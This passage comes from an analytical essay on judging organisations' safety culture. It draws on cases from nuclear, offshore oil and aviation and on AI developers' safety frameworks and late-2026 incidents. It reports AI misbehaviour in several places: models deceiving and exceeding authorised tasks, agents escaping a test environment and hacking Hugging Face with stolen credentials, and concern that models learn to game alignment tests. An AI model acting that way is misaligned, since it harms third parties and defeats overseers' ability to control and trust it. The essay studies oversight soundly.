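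In an interview, the assessor can ask for an example, and someone who agrees that safety takes priority may struggle to say when it last did. But interviews take much longer, and a company can prepare its staff for them, as Boeing's lawyers did with some employees who met the expert panel.

One way to assess safety culture is to watch people at work. Lamar University's *NAS Safety Culture Guidance Document*, written for the offshore industry, combines a walk through the facility with a review of past incident investigations. An observer can see whether workers wear harnesses, though they may be more careful when they know someone is watching. An observer would see less at an AI company, where people make the important decisions in launch meetings and message threads. The observer could ask to sit in on the meetings, but staff could have the frank conversation somewhere else.

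*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA sends expert teams to nuclear plants to apply all three methods and examine the plants' past decisions. The paper suggests that, as part of showing that their risks are acceptable, developers of high-risk AI might have to supply evidence of their safety culture or get high enough scores from independent assessors.

The best-known maturity scale has five levels. In a "pathological" organisation, people care only about not getting caught. A "reactive" one pays attention to safety after an accident, a "calculative" one relies on rules and systems, and a "proactive" one looks for problems in advance. In a "generative" organisation, safety is part of every job. Directors find the scale easy to understand, but staff can usually tell which answers would earn the highest rating.

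### What lies beneath the answers

A questionnaire records what staff say, so it measures safety climate. Whether it also measures safety culture depends on what culture is. Edgar Schein, the American psychologist whose model most researchers use, distinguished three levels of culture. Artefacts are what a visitor can see, such as documents and behaviour. Espoused values are what people say matters to them. Basic assumptions are beliefs that members of the organisation take for granted and no longer notice.

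At the hiring-software company that shipped on schedule, the risk assessment is an artefact and "fairness comes first" might be an espoused value. The basic assumption might be that any serious fault will show up in customers' complaints. No employee would mention this in a survey, because to them it is how software works. The assumption is also wrong, because rejected applicants aren't customers.

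Schöbel, Klostermann and colleagues (2017), in *Digging deeper! Insights from a multi-method assessment of safety culture*, looked for such assumptions at two German nuclear plants. At the first, after a month of observation and 12 interviews, they listed 64 work practices, such as whether employees report safety deficiencies. They asked 24 middle managers how fully the plant applied each practice, and compared the practices with the values people professed. If managers preach compliance but tolerate violations, for example, some unspoken belief probably explains the gap. The method goes deeper than a questionnaire, but it takes far more time and still starts from managers' opinions of their own plant.

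Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can adjust a culture. *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik, 2015) describes one view of culture as something an organisation has, which managers can measure and improve, and another of culture as something an organisation is, which develops out of everything its members do. Frank Guldenmund, a Dutch safety researcher, connects the disagreement to people's professions. Anthropologists try to understand a culture from the inside, psychologists score it with questionnaires, and consultants compare it with an ideal. He doubts that questionnaires can capture something so complex.

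The dispute matters in practice because a company's culture shapes its programme to improve that culture. A company that counts completed safety courses, as Boeing did, will probably count completed culture courses too.

Since 2001, Norway has required oil companies to promote a sound health, safety and environment culture, but its rules don't define one. Officials told Bye and colleagues that they had wanted companies to look at management and working conditions, but that companies concentrated on individual workers. Investigators sometimes reasoned in a circle, treating frequent rule-breaking as evidence of a poor culture and then blaming the rule-breaking on that culture. After press reports and complaints from companies and unions, the regulator decided to refer to culture very sparingly in its investigations.

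*How to assess safety culture?*, published by the French safety institute Icsi, avoids the word "measurement" in favour of "diagnosis". But a score can be useful even if nobody agrees on what it measures, as long as organisations with better scores later have fewer accidents.

### Whether better scores go with better safety

The most thorough test comes from the American nuclear industry. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is based on a survey from the summer of 2010 that covered 63 sites, 97% of those in operation. Of 6,333 people invited, 2,876 gave usable answers, about 46 at each site. Respondents rated 110 statements from 1 to 7. The researchers dropped 50 statements, averaged the ratings of the other 60 for each site, and compared the averages with data from the regulator and from INPO, the industry's own inspection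 body.

The table gives some of the correlations with the overall score. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that sites with better scores had fewer problems. Asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Staff complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that suggest wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
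| Human errors | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Morrow and colleagues calculated 22 such correlations for the overall score, and 13 were significant. Chance alone would produce about one, although the measures overlap, so the 13 are not independent. The relationships are real but modest. A correlation of −0.37 means roughly that, of two plants picked at random, the one with the better score will have fewer shutdowns about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

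The figures for 2010 include the months before the survey, when a run of shutdowns could have made staff gloomier. The figures for 2011 avoid this problem, but a plant with old equipment might have both unhappy staff and frequent shutdowns in any year. The researchers say their data can't show that culture caused the difference.

They found no significant link between the overall score and workplace accidents, and suggest that such accidents have less to do with an organisation's safety culture. That conclusion may be too strong, because with 63 sites a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, and the 2011 correlation fell just short of that.

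Other industries show a similar pattern. Morrow and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis of 11 studies by Jeremy Beus and others, which found an average correlation of −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and its injury rate, or about 6% of the variation in injuries. Climate scores correlate much more strongly with how safely employees say they behave (0.43 to 0.61), but this is weaker evidence if the same people answered both sets of questions.

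Two findings from the nuclear survey are useful for designing a similar survey of AI companies. Staff gave an average of 6.54 out of 7 to statements about their own responsibility for safety, and these answers were unrelated to most of their plant's results. People evidently judge their workplace more critically than themselves, so it is better to ask about the workplace. The published statistics also imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual scores was between plants and the rest was between colleagues at the same plant, which fits poorly with defining safety culture as shared values.

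Such a survey would be much harder to test on AI developers. If the sample were only the six companies in the White House accord, a correlation would have to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and none of the nuclear results came close to that.

### Surveys before an accident

On 28 November 2004, workers on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform, were pulling tubing out of a damaged well when the tubing sucked gas up from below. Gas rose through the seabed until the water under the platform seemed to boil. Helicopters evacuated most of the crew, but 35 people stayed. They risked igniting the gas by restarting the generators to pump heavy mud into the well, and stopped the blowout the next morning. According to Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A*, the Norwegian regulator concluded that only chance and favourable circumstances had prevented a major accident.

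The platform's operator, Statoil, had surveyed safety culture on Snorre A in 2003, with favourable results. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen (2009) compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout and found that the investigators described almost the opposite of what staff had reported. The regulator found poor risk assessments, breaches of internal rules and too little involvement by management. A later analysis for the company, summarised in Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), also found that professional objections and critical questions had not been welcome enough.

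The staff may have rated their workplace too favourably, but the survey and the investigation could also differ for other reasons. Of the 28 rule breaches the regulator counted, 21 occurred on land, during planning, and a survey of people on the platform would largely have missed the people who made those mistakes. Statoil had also taken over the platform only in January 2003, and its later changes left responsibilities unclear, so the organisation that planned the work in 2004 differed somewhat from the one surveyed. Finally, the investigators knew about the blowout, which would have made it hard for them to describe the culture as healthy.

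The survey may even have been accurate about the crew. The regulator praised the commitment of those who stayed. An article in World Oil (2008) attributes the loss of control to a culture of optimising business performance and the recovery to the crew's imagination, although the crew violated several safety regulations when they restored the power.

*‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) repeats Antonsen's comparison for a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. In September 2013, 31 of the squadron's 76 members chose from descriptions that matched the five rungs of the maturity ladder. The researchers shuffled the descriptions and worded them neutrally to hide which was best. The answers placed the squadron quite high on the ladder. For example, 63% chose the top-rung statement that the organisation trusts crews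 to recognise when they should question a rule. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. Investigators found that the crew had departed from standard radio calls and turned without the loadmaster's clearance.

The title claims too much, since one accident in one squadron can't show that good scores predict bad outcomes. The two assessments also used different criteria. The survey gave its highest mark for freedom to depart from rules, while the investigators counted each departure as a fault, so the two assessments would have conflicted for any crew that used its own judgement, however safely it flew. But the case supports the researchers' warning that a good result can become a "check in the box" and create an illusion of safety.

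Surveys sometimes reveal safety problems before a serious accident. Consultants surveyed workers about safety at BP's Texas City refinery and reported their findings two months before an explosion there killed 15 people in March 2005. ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* quotes some of the answers. One worker wrote, "After an incident, we add more detail to the procedure and fire the victim." Another complained of being asked to "manage seat belts but disregard the things that can kill you".

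The workers made these comments in their own words, and an average score would have hidden them. The remark about seat belts also shows why *Assessing safety culture* (Wright, Canham and Watson, 2017) discusses specifying which kind of safety an assessment covers. A refinery may be good at preventing falls but bad at preventing explosions. If a survey at an AI company asks only about "safety", one engineer may think of offensive chatbot answers and another of biological weapons, and the average of their scores will give little information about either.

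### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, explain why companies have so much to show an assessor. Safety work is everything people do mainly to manage safety, such as risk assessments, training and audits. The safety of work is whether anyone gets hurt. Because a year without accidents may only have been lucky, the safety of work is very hard to demonstrate, so companies present evidence of safety work instead.

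Rae and Provan don't regard this as fraud. They argue that a company that did no safety work could not convince anyone it was doing enough, and could not operate. Meyer and Rowan said much the same about formal structures in general. But some safety work makes the job safer, and an assessor who sees only the paperwork can't tell which work does.

The critical blog post *Smoke screen safety* summarises Rae and Provan's four kinds of safety work. At an AI company, *social* safety work might be a speech about responsibility, *demonstrated* safety work might be a report to a regulator, and *administrative* safety work might be an approval form. *Physical* safety work means changing the working environment itself, and the nearest equivalent at an AI company would be changing the model. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* that safety professionals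 concentrate on the first three kinds and find physical changes hard to achieve within their organisations. Many could not state an objective for their tasks.

In 2018 Rae, Provan and two colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that exist in the name of safety but add nothing to it. Clutter builds up when forms duplicate one another, when people apply a rule for a dangerous task to harmless ones, and when instructions become more detailed than necessary. For instance, a developer may require a bias assessment for its hiring software and then, to be consistent, for the tool that books its meeting rooms.

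Adding a procedure is easier than removing one, because a manager who introduces a form after an incident looks responsible, while one who abolishes it may be blamed for the next incident. Similarly, a union, a consumer group and a developer on a standards committee may each win one extra document, and none of them has much reason to argue for removing the others'. Stakeholder input could therefore make a standard longer without making anyone safer. It is hard to tell which documents are clutter, though, because a form that has been useless for five years may reveal a serious fault in the sixth.

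The same doubt applies to management system standards such as EN 18286. Comcare's *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a talk for Australian inspectors, asks what evidence they have that regulating management systems makes front-line work safer.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Some evidence of safety culture is much more informative than other evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 firms have a strong safety culture, so an assessor who knows nothing else about a firm should give it a 30% chance of having one. Suppose also that 95% of the strong firms and 85% of the weak ones publish a safety policy, while 60% of the strong firms and 10% of the weak ones have ever accepted a costly delay for the sake of safety.

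| What the assessor finds | Strong firms | Weak firms | Chance that the firm is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published policy | 285 | 595 | 285 / 880 = 32% |
| No published policy | 15 | 105 | 15 / 120 = 13% |
| A costly delay | 180 | 70 | 180 / 250 = 72% |
| No costly delay | 120 | 630 | 120 / 750 = 16% |

A policy raises the chance that a firm is strong only from 30% to 32%, because weak firms have policies too. A delay raises it to 72%. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds that a firm is strong by how many times more likely the evidence is at a strong firm than at a weak one. That ratio is about 1.1 for a policy. For a delay, it is 60% divided by 10%, or 6, so odds of 3 to 7 become 18 to 7.

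Collecting more documents helps less than one might expect. If the policy and four other documents each had the same ratio and were independent, they would together raise the chance to 43%. But they are unlikely to be independent, because the compliance team that wrote the policy probably wrote the other four. Anyone who rates AI companies mainly on what they publish has this problem.

A missing policy is more informative than a policy, since writing one is easy and a firm that hasn't done so is probably weak. A standard can therefore reasonably require a policy, as long as nobody treats it as proof of a good culture. The absence of a delay is harder to interpret, because a strong firm may have planned so well that it never needed one. For this reason, the example assumes that 40% of strong firms have no delay.

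Nobody knows the real percentages for AI companies. To estimate them, assessors would have to study companies closely enough to judge their cultures by other means, then count how many had policies and delays.

### What an AI assessor could look for

Evidence of safety culture is good if a company with a weak culture would find it expensive or difficult to produce. The following four kinds probably qualify, but a determined company could fake each of them.

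| Evidence | Why it would be rarer in a weak culture | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers reversed a decision because of a safety finding | It costs money and embarrasses whoever made the decision | Give a safety reason for a delay that unfinished software caused |
| Staff raised concerns and got answers | Staff have to trust the channel, and somebody has to do the work | Log trivial concerns and close them quickly |
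| The safety team kept its people and computing power before a deadline | Managers are tempted to borrow both | Leave the budget unchanged but lend the staff to the product team |
| Staff know the safety procedures | People forget procedures they never use | Coach staff before the visit |

An assessor can make faking harder by asking for records that staff wrote before they knew anyone would check. If a company says it delayed a launch for safety, messages from that week should show somebody arguing about the safety finding. Records of who used the company's computers in the two weeks before a launch reveal more than the annual budget. To check procedures, the assessor could ask an engineer what happened the last time a test failed, because that answer is harder to rehearse than a definition.

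All four kinds of evidence would become less reliable if a licence or a large contract depended on them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Suppose weak firms learn that assessors give credit for delays, and some announce an unrealistically early launch date, then postpone it and cite safety. If 40% of weak firms now have a delay to show, instead of 10%, a delay raises the chance that a firm is strong only to 39%. If 60% do, a delay is no longer evidence that a firm is strong. Assessors can slow this decline by counting only delays that cost the company a lot of money, since few weak firms would pay that much for a good report.

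Culture assessments have already carried such stakes. In 2009 Norway's rail safety authority gave the national rail administration a three-year authorisation on condition that it improve its safety management, including its safety culture. The administration then commissioned an outside firm to assess the culture and to repeat the assessment about a year and a half later (Rolfsen, 2017, *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*). Managers in that position have an obvious reason to improve the culture, but also to seek better answers in the assessment without improving it.

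Wasil and colleagues propose that AI developers might need sufficiently high scores. This requirement would create the same incentive, and someone would have to decide what score is high enough. Morrow and colleagues point out that even the nuclear industry has no established threshold for a healthy safety culture.

Inspectors can make an indicator harder to game by varying their questions and not announcing them. The drafters of a standard can't do this, because companies must be able to read what the standard requires. If JTC 21 wrote indicators of safety culture into a European standard, companies could comment on them in the public enquiry, and those with experts on the committee would know about them from the first draft.

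## What AI companies do under the standards

Few outsiders can watch an AI company decide whether to release a model, so most evidence starts with what companies write about themselves. These documents are more useful as evidence when someone can compare them with what the company did.

### Grades for written promises

In December 2025 researchers from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies, graded the frontier safety frameworks of twelve developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, divided into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process.

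On each criterion, a company scored 0% if its framework did not mention the practice, 25% if it addressed the practice partly and with few details, and 50% if it gave decent information but left important gaps. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers set a deliberately demanding benchmark, but a company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices such as risk committees from older industries, whereas good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. If they are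 right, many companies could improve their governance promises by using existing practices.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The three highest scores show what counted as evidence.

| Company | Score | What the framework offers |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 75% | Risk-aware practices in daily work, interviews with engineering teams, regular safety drills |
| Anthropic | 50% | Mandatory periodic training in information security |
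| xAI | 50% | A possible survey of employees' views on future developments in AI |

A regulator could learn little from a security course about what managers do when a launch is late. xAI got half marks for a survey it might never hold. On a separate criterion about speaking up, Anthropic scored 90% for promising anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but does not promise to protect the people who use it. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

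The scores grade documents, so a careless company with a well-written framework may score higher than a careful one with a short framework. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The researchers also checked only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could score well for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

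Repeated grading can at least show when promises become weaker. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils involved in decisions, while the third version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, but it published its reasons at length, so outsiders can dispute them.

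### What companies report about themselves

Companies can also voluntarily report on their practices under the Hiroshima AI Process, a code of conduct that the G7 countries launched during Japan's presidency in 2023. Organisations published 25 reports in 2025 and submitted another 31 between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

The form's seven themes, which include risk evaluation, security and incident management, cover the code's eleven actions. The OECD simplified the form in 2026 and combined tick-box answers with written descriptions for several questions. Readers can now count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one describes it.

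The OECD's analysts present the reports as evidence of how organisations turn commitments into practice. A ticked box shows only that the organisation claims to follow a practice. The descriptions are more useful if they are specific. An employee, a customer or an auditor could check a claim that a named team reviewed every release last year, but would find it much harder to check a claim that the company takes incidents seriously. Reporting is also voluntary, so the 31 reports are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

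### Whom developers consult

Guidance for AI developers often calls for involving affected people in system design, which is separate from involving them in drafting standards. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared this guidance with practice. It reviewed 56 documents from 29 governments, international bodies and other organisations outside the private sector. It then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Most survey answers concerned one particular system the practitioner had worked on.

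Of the 29 organisations, 26 hoped that participation would shift power over decisions towards affected people, but only 11% of the practitioners gave this as a reason for involving stakeholders. The most common reason, given by 58%, was to understand stakeholders' needs. The interviews suggest that practitioners mainly meant the needs of customers and users.

| Group | Practitioners who said their system affected the group | Practitioners who involved it |
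|---|---|---|
| People affected by the system who do not use it | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Rejected job applicants belong in the first row of the table. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group than practitioners who did not expect this.

Companies also tended to consult people late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), and a company has usually decided what a product is for by the time it runs these tests. None of the ten interviewees had chosen a system's purpose together with its users or the people it would affect. One interviewee, who had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, described management's response as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

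The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 practitioners through a paid survey platform, so the sample may not represent the industry. The interviewees volunteered and were probably keener on stakeholder participation than most of their colleagues, which makes what they said more discouraging.

Only 28% of the practitioners surveyed said they involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked this among their most important reasons. A legal duty to consult rejected applicants might therefore change whom developers talk to. The annex to draft EN 18286 that describes such consultation is optional, so it gives developers much less reason to consult these applicants.

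### Hiring software in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers in the city who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a very low one, though rejected applicants might then use the figures in a discrimination case.

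Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the tool's output must be the only criterion, count for more than any other criterion, or overrule human conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool qualifies. One that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may honestly believe that its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad audit. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers had a covered tool, but only 9% if 200 did.

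In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible city department had relied mainly on complaints, and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Few complaints are to be expected, since applicants who get no notice may never learn that software rejected them. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's information line did not reach the right department.

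The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may be lawful, given how much the law leaves to employers. But the difference suggests that the city's count depended heavily on how thoroughly its officials checked.

### Frameworks and releases

Frontier developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, whereas employers in New York had to follow a text that the city had written. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the campaign group the Midas Project, collects cases in which a company's release seemed to conflict with its framework.

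In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to it because it was designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%. The lower score may reflect a real improvement, but it also looks like the auditors' pollution readings in Gujarat, which tended to fall just below the legal limit. An outsider could learn more by testing the model on new questions of the same kind, because a model that had only learned the test would do worse on them.

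OpenAI had a similar dispute over wording when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it admits it has no robust way to test. Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the question before the release.

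OpenAI may have sincerely read its framework that way. Notes that the clause's drafters wrote before the model existed would help show what they meant.

### Anthropic and its outside reviewers

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. In its August 2026 report, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

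METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but more because the models' abilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

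Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was also critical, concluding that part of the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. If Anthropic cared only about appearances, it would probably have looked for a gentler reviewer.

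But Anthropic also set the terms of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from its internal report, and a headline that outside experts agree the risk is low is good publicity. Improving its monitoring because of the review would count strongly in Anthropic's favour, especially if that meant delaying something profitable. If the next report has the same weaknesses, the review will have helped the company's reputation more than safety.

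METR had much more access for two assessments about AI systems that speed up AI research, which it published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, and also said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic used its right to redact this time, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. That might be a safety reason, since faster competitors would leave everyone less time to prepare, but a company would also say this to protect its trade secrets. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe in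 general terms what was missing. A regulator with both the redacted and unredacted versions could judge whether the missing passages reflected worse on Anthropic than the rest.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. Companies should be able to correct a badly chosen threshold, but they may also be tempted to move one that a model is about to cross. Dated drafts would show whether staff proposed the new threshold before or after they saw the model's results.

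The August report also disclosed that Anthropic's software filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this in its own report. The lapse also shows that a company can describe a safeguard accurately for most users and still fail to notice or fix a large exception. Which of these happened matters for judging the company's culture. If an engineer found the gap in April and the company closed it that week, its reporting worked, but if somebody had raised it the previous summer, managers had ignored a warning.

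### A shelved model and three dismissals at OpenAI

Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

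The delay counts in OpenAI's favour. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held it back for purely commercial reasons. The delay may also have done little commercial harm, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Messages from September would show whether the managers responsible for sales wanted to go ahead and the safety team overruled them. It would also help to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra had to meet the same pass marks on the same tests.

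Even then, a pass might be weak evidence of safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is hard to tell whether training makes models safer or merely teaches them to do well on alignment tests. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. She also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down part of their training after a series of incidents. Slowing training costs more than writing a new policy, although outsiders would need the training records to know how much it cost.

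One of those incidents led indirectly to a dispute about staff. OpenAI revealed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August. In early October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

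*OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News) reports that OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the researchers' side. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

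A company with an excellent safety culture still needs confidentiality rules, because it would struggle to share secrets with outside evaluators if its own staff ignored those rules. Even INSAG accepted punishment for gross negligence. But a company that only wanted to look open would invite an evaluator and then punish employees who spoke to the evaluator too frankly.

To choose between these accounts, an outsider would need to read the policy and the messages that OpenAI says broke it. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had treated sales or engineering staff more leniently for sharing similar material outside the company.

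Whoever is right, the dismissals could make remaining staff less willing to speak up. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. If staff now believe that speaking frankly to an evaluator can get them fired, some will keep quiet even if they are wrong. An evaluator could check for this by comparing the number of concerns staff raised before and after October, though a fall might also mean that there was less to report.

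### Doubts among staff at both companies

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found the stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

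INSAG wanted individuals to have a questioning attitude, and these employees seem to have one. Both companies had so far kept the models off the market. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The report could equally describe companies whose staff worry while managers carry on. People who trust their managers to act on a concern have less reason to take it to a journalist. A model that only employees use can also do harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. "Many employees" might mean forty people or several thousand, and those who talk to reporters are unlikely to be typical. An anonymous survey by an outside organisation would show how many employees are worried. It would be more important to find out whether anyone had formally asked to stop using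 one of these models internally, and what managers decided.

### Fines for breaking promises

Two sets of laws now give some of these commitments legal force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

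California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with yearly sales of $50 billion, the European maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

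SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. An evaluator such as METR is neither, so it is doubtful that the law would cover conversations like Korbak's.

The California law gives companies a reason to promise less by making it risky to break a promise. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The more detailed policy stayed voluntary. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic followed the compliance framework would probably find that it did, but would learn little about whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

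Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility in an exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The argument has some merit, because a company that learns something new about a model should not have to keep following an outdated rule for fear of a fine. Gallagher also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53 may be better for not prescribing what frameworks contain, since the technology changes too quickly for legislators to choose the best standards.

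By early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission was publicly known to have fined a developer for breaking its own framework. The Commission may carry out the first real examination of developers' conduct. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

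Officials would then ask what the companies did to contain their models, as well as what they wrote about it. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, a developer may have to write a framework for handling severe risks and still escape scrutiny of what happens in its own laboratory.

### Whether it matters who wrote the rules

Some of this conduct is easier to trace to the wording of a rule than to the people who influenced that wording. Employers in New York could decide that their tools fell outside Local Law 144 because the city defined the covered tools narrowly. Alexandra Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society group, complained about this in 2023. Critics had been able to speak at the city's two public hearings on its rules, but they did not get the broader definition they wanted,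 and many employers published nothing. A broader definition would have removed one excuse for publishing nothing, but it would not have made city officials look harder for violations.

The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and xAI's threshold also depended on how to interpret texts that the companies had written themselves. If an outsider had written them, people could at least have asked someone other than the companies what the texts meant.

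SB 53 is a better test of the idea that companies follow rules more willingly if they helped to write them. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in the law and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic then wrote a thinner framework to comply with it, which does not fit well with the hope that participation produces commitment. But Amodei also lists supporting the law among the things that were commercially costly to Anthropic, and the company's lawyers would have had good reason to recommend a short framework whoever had drafted the law. No similar company faced the same duties without taking part in the drafting, so nobody can say what difference taking part made.

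Comparing Meta, which refused to sign the Code of Practice, with the companies that signed it would not isolate the effect of stakeholder input either. Meta differs from the signatories in many other ways, and its views also reached the drafters.

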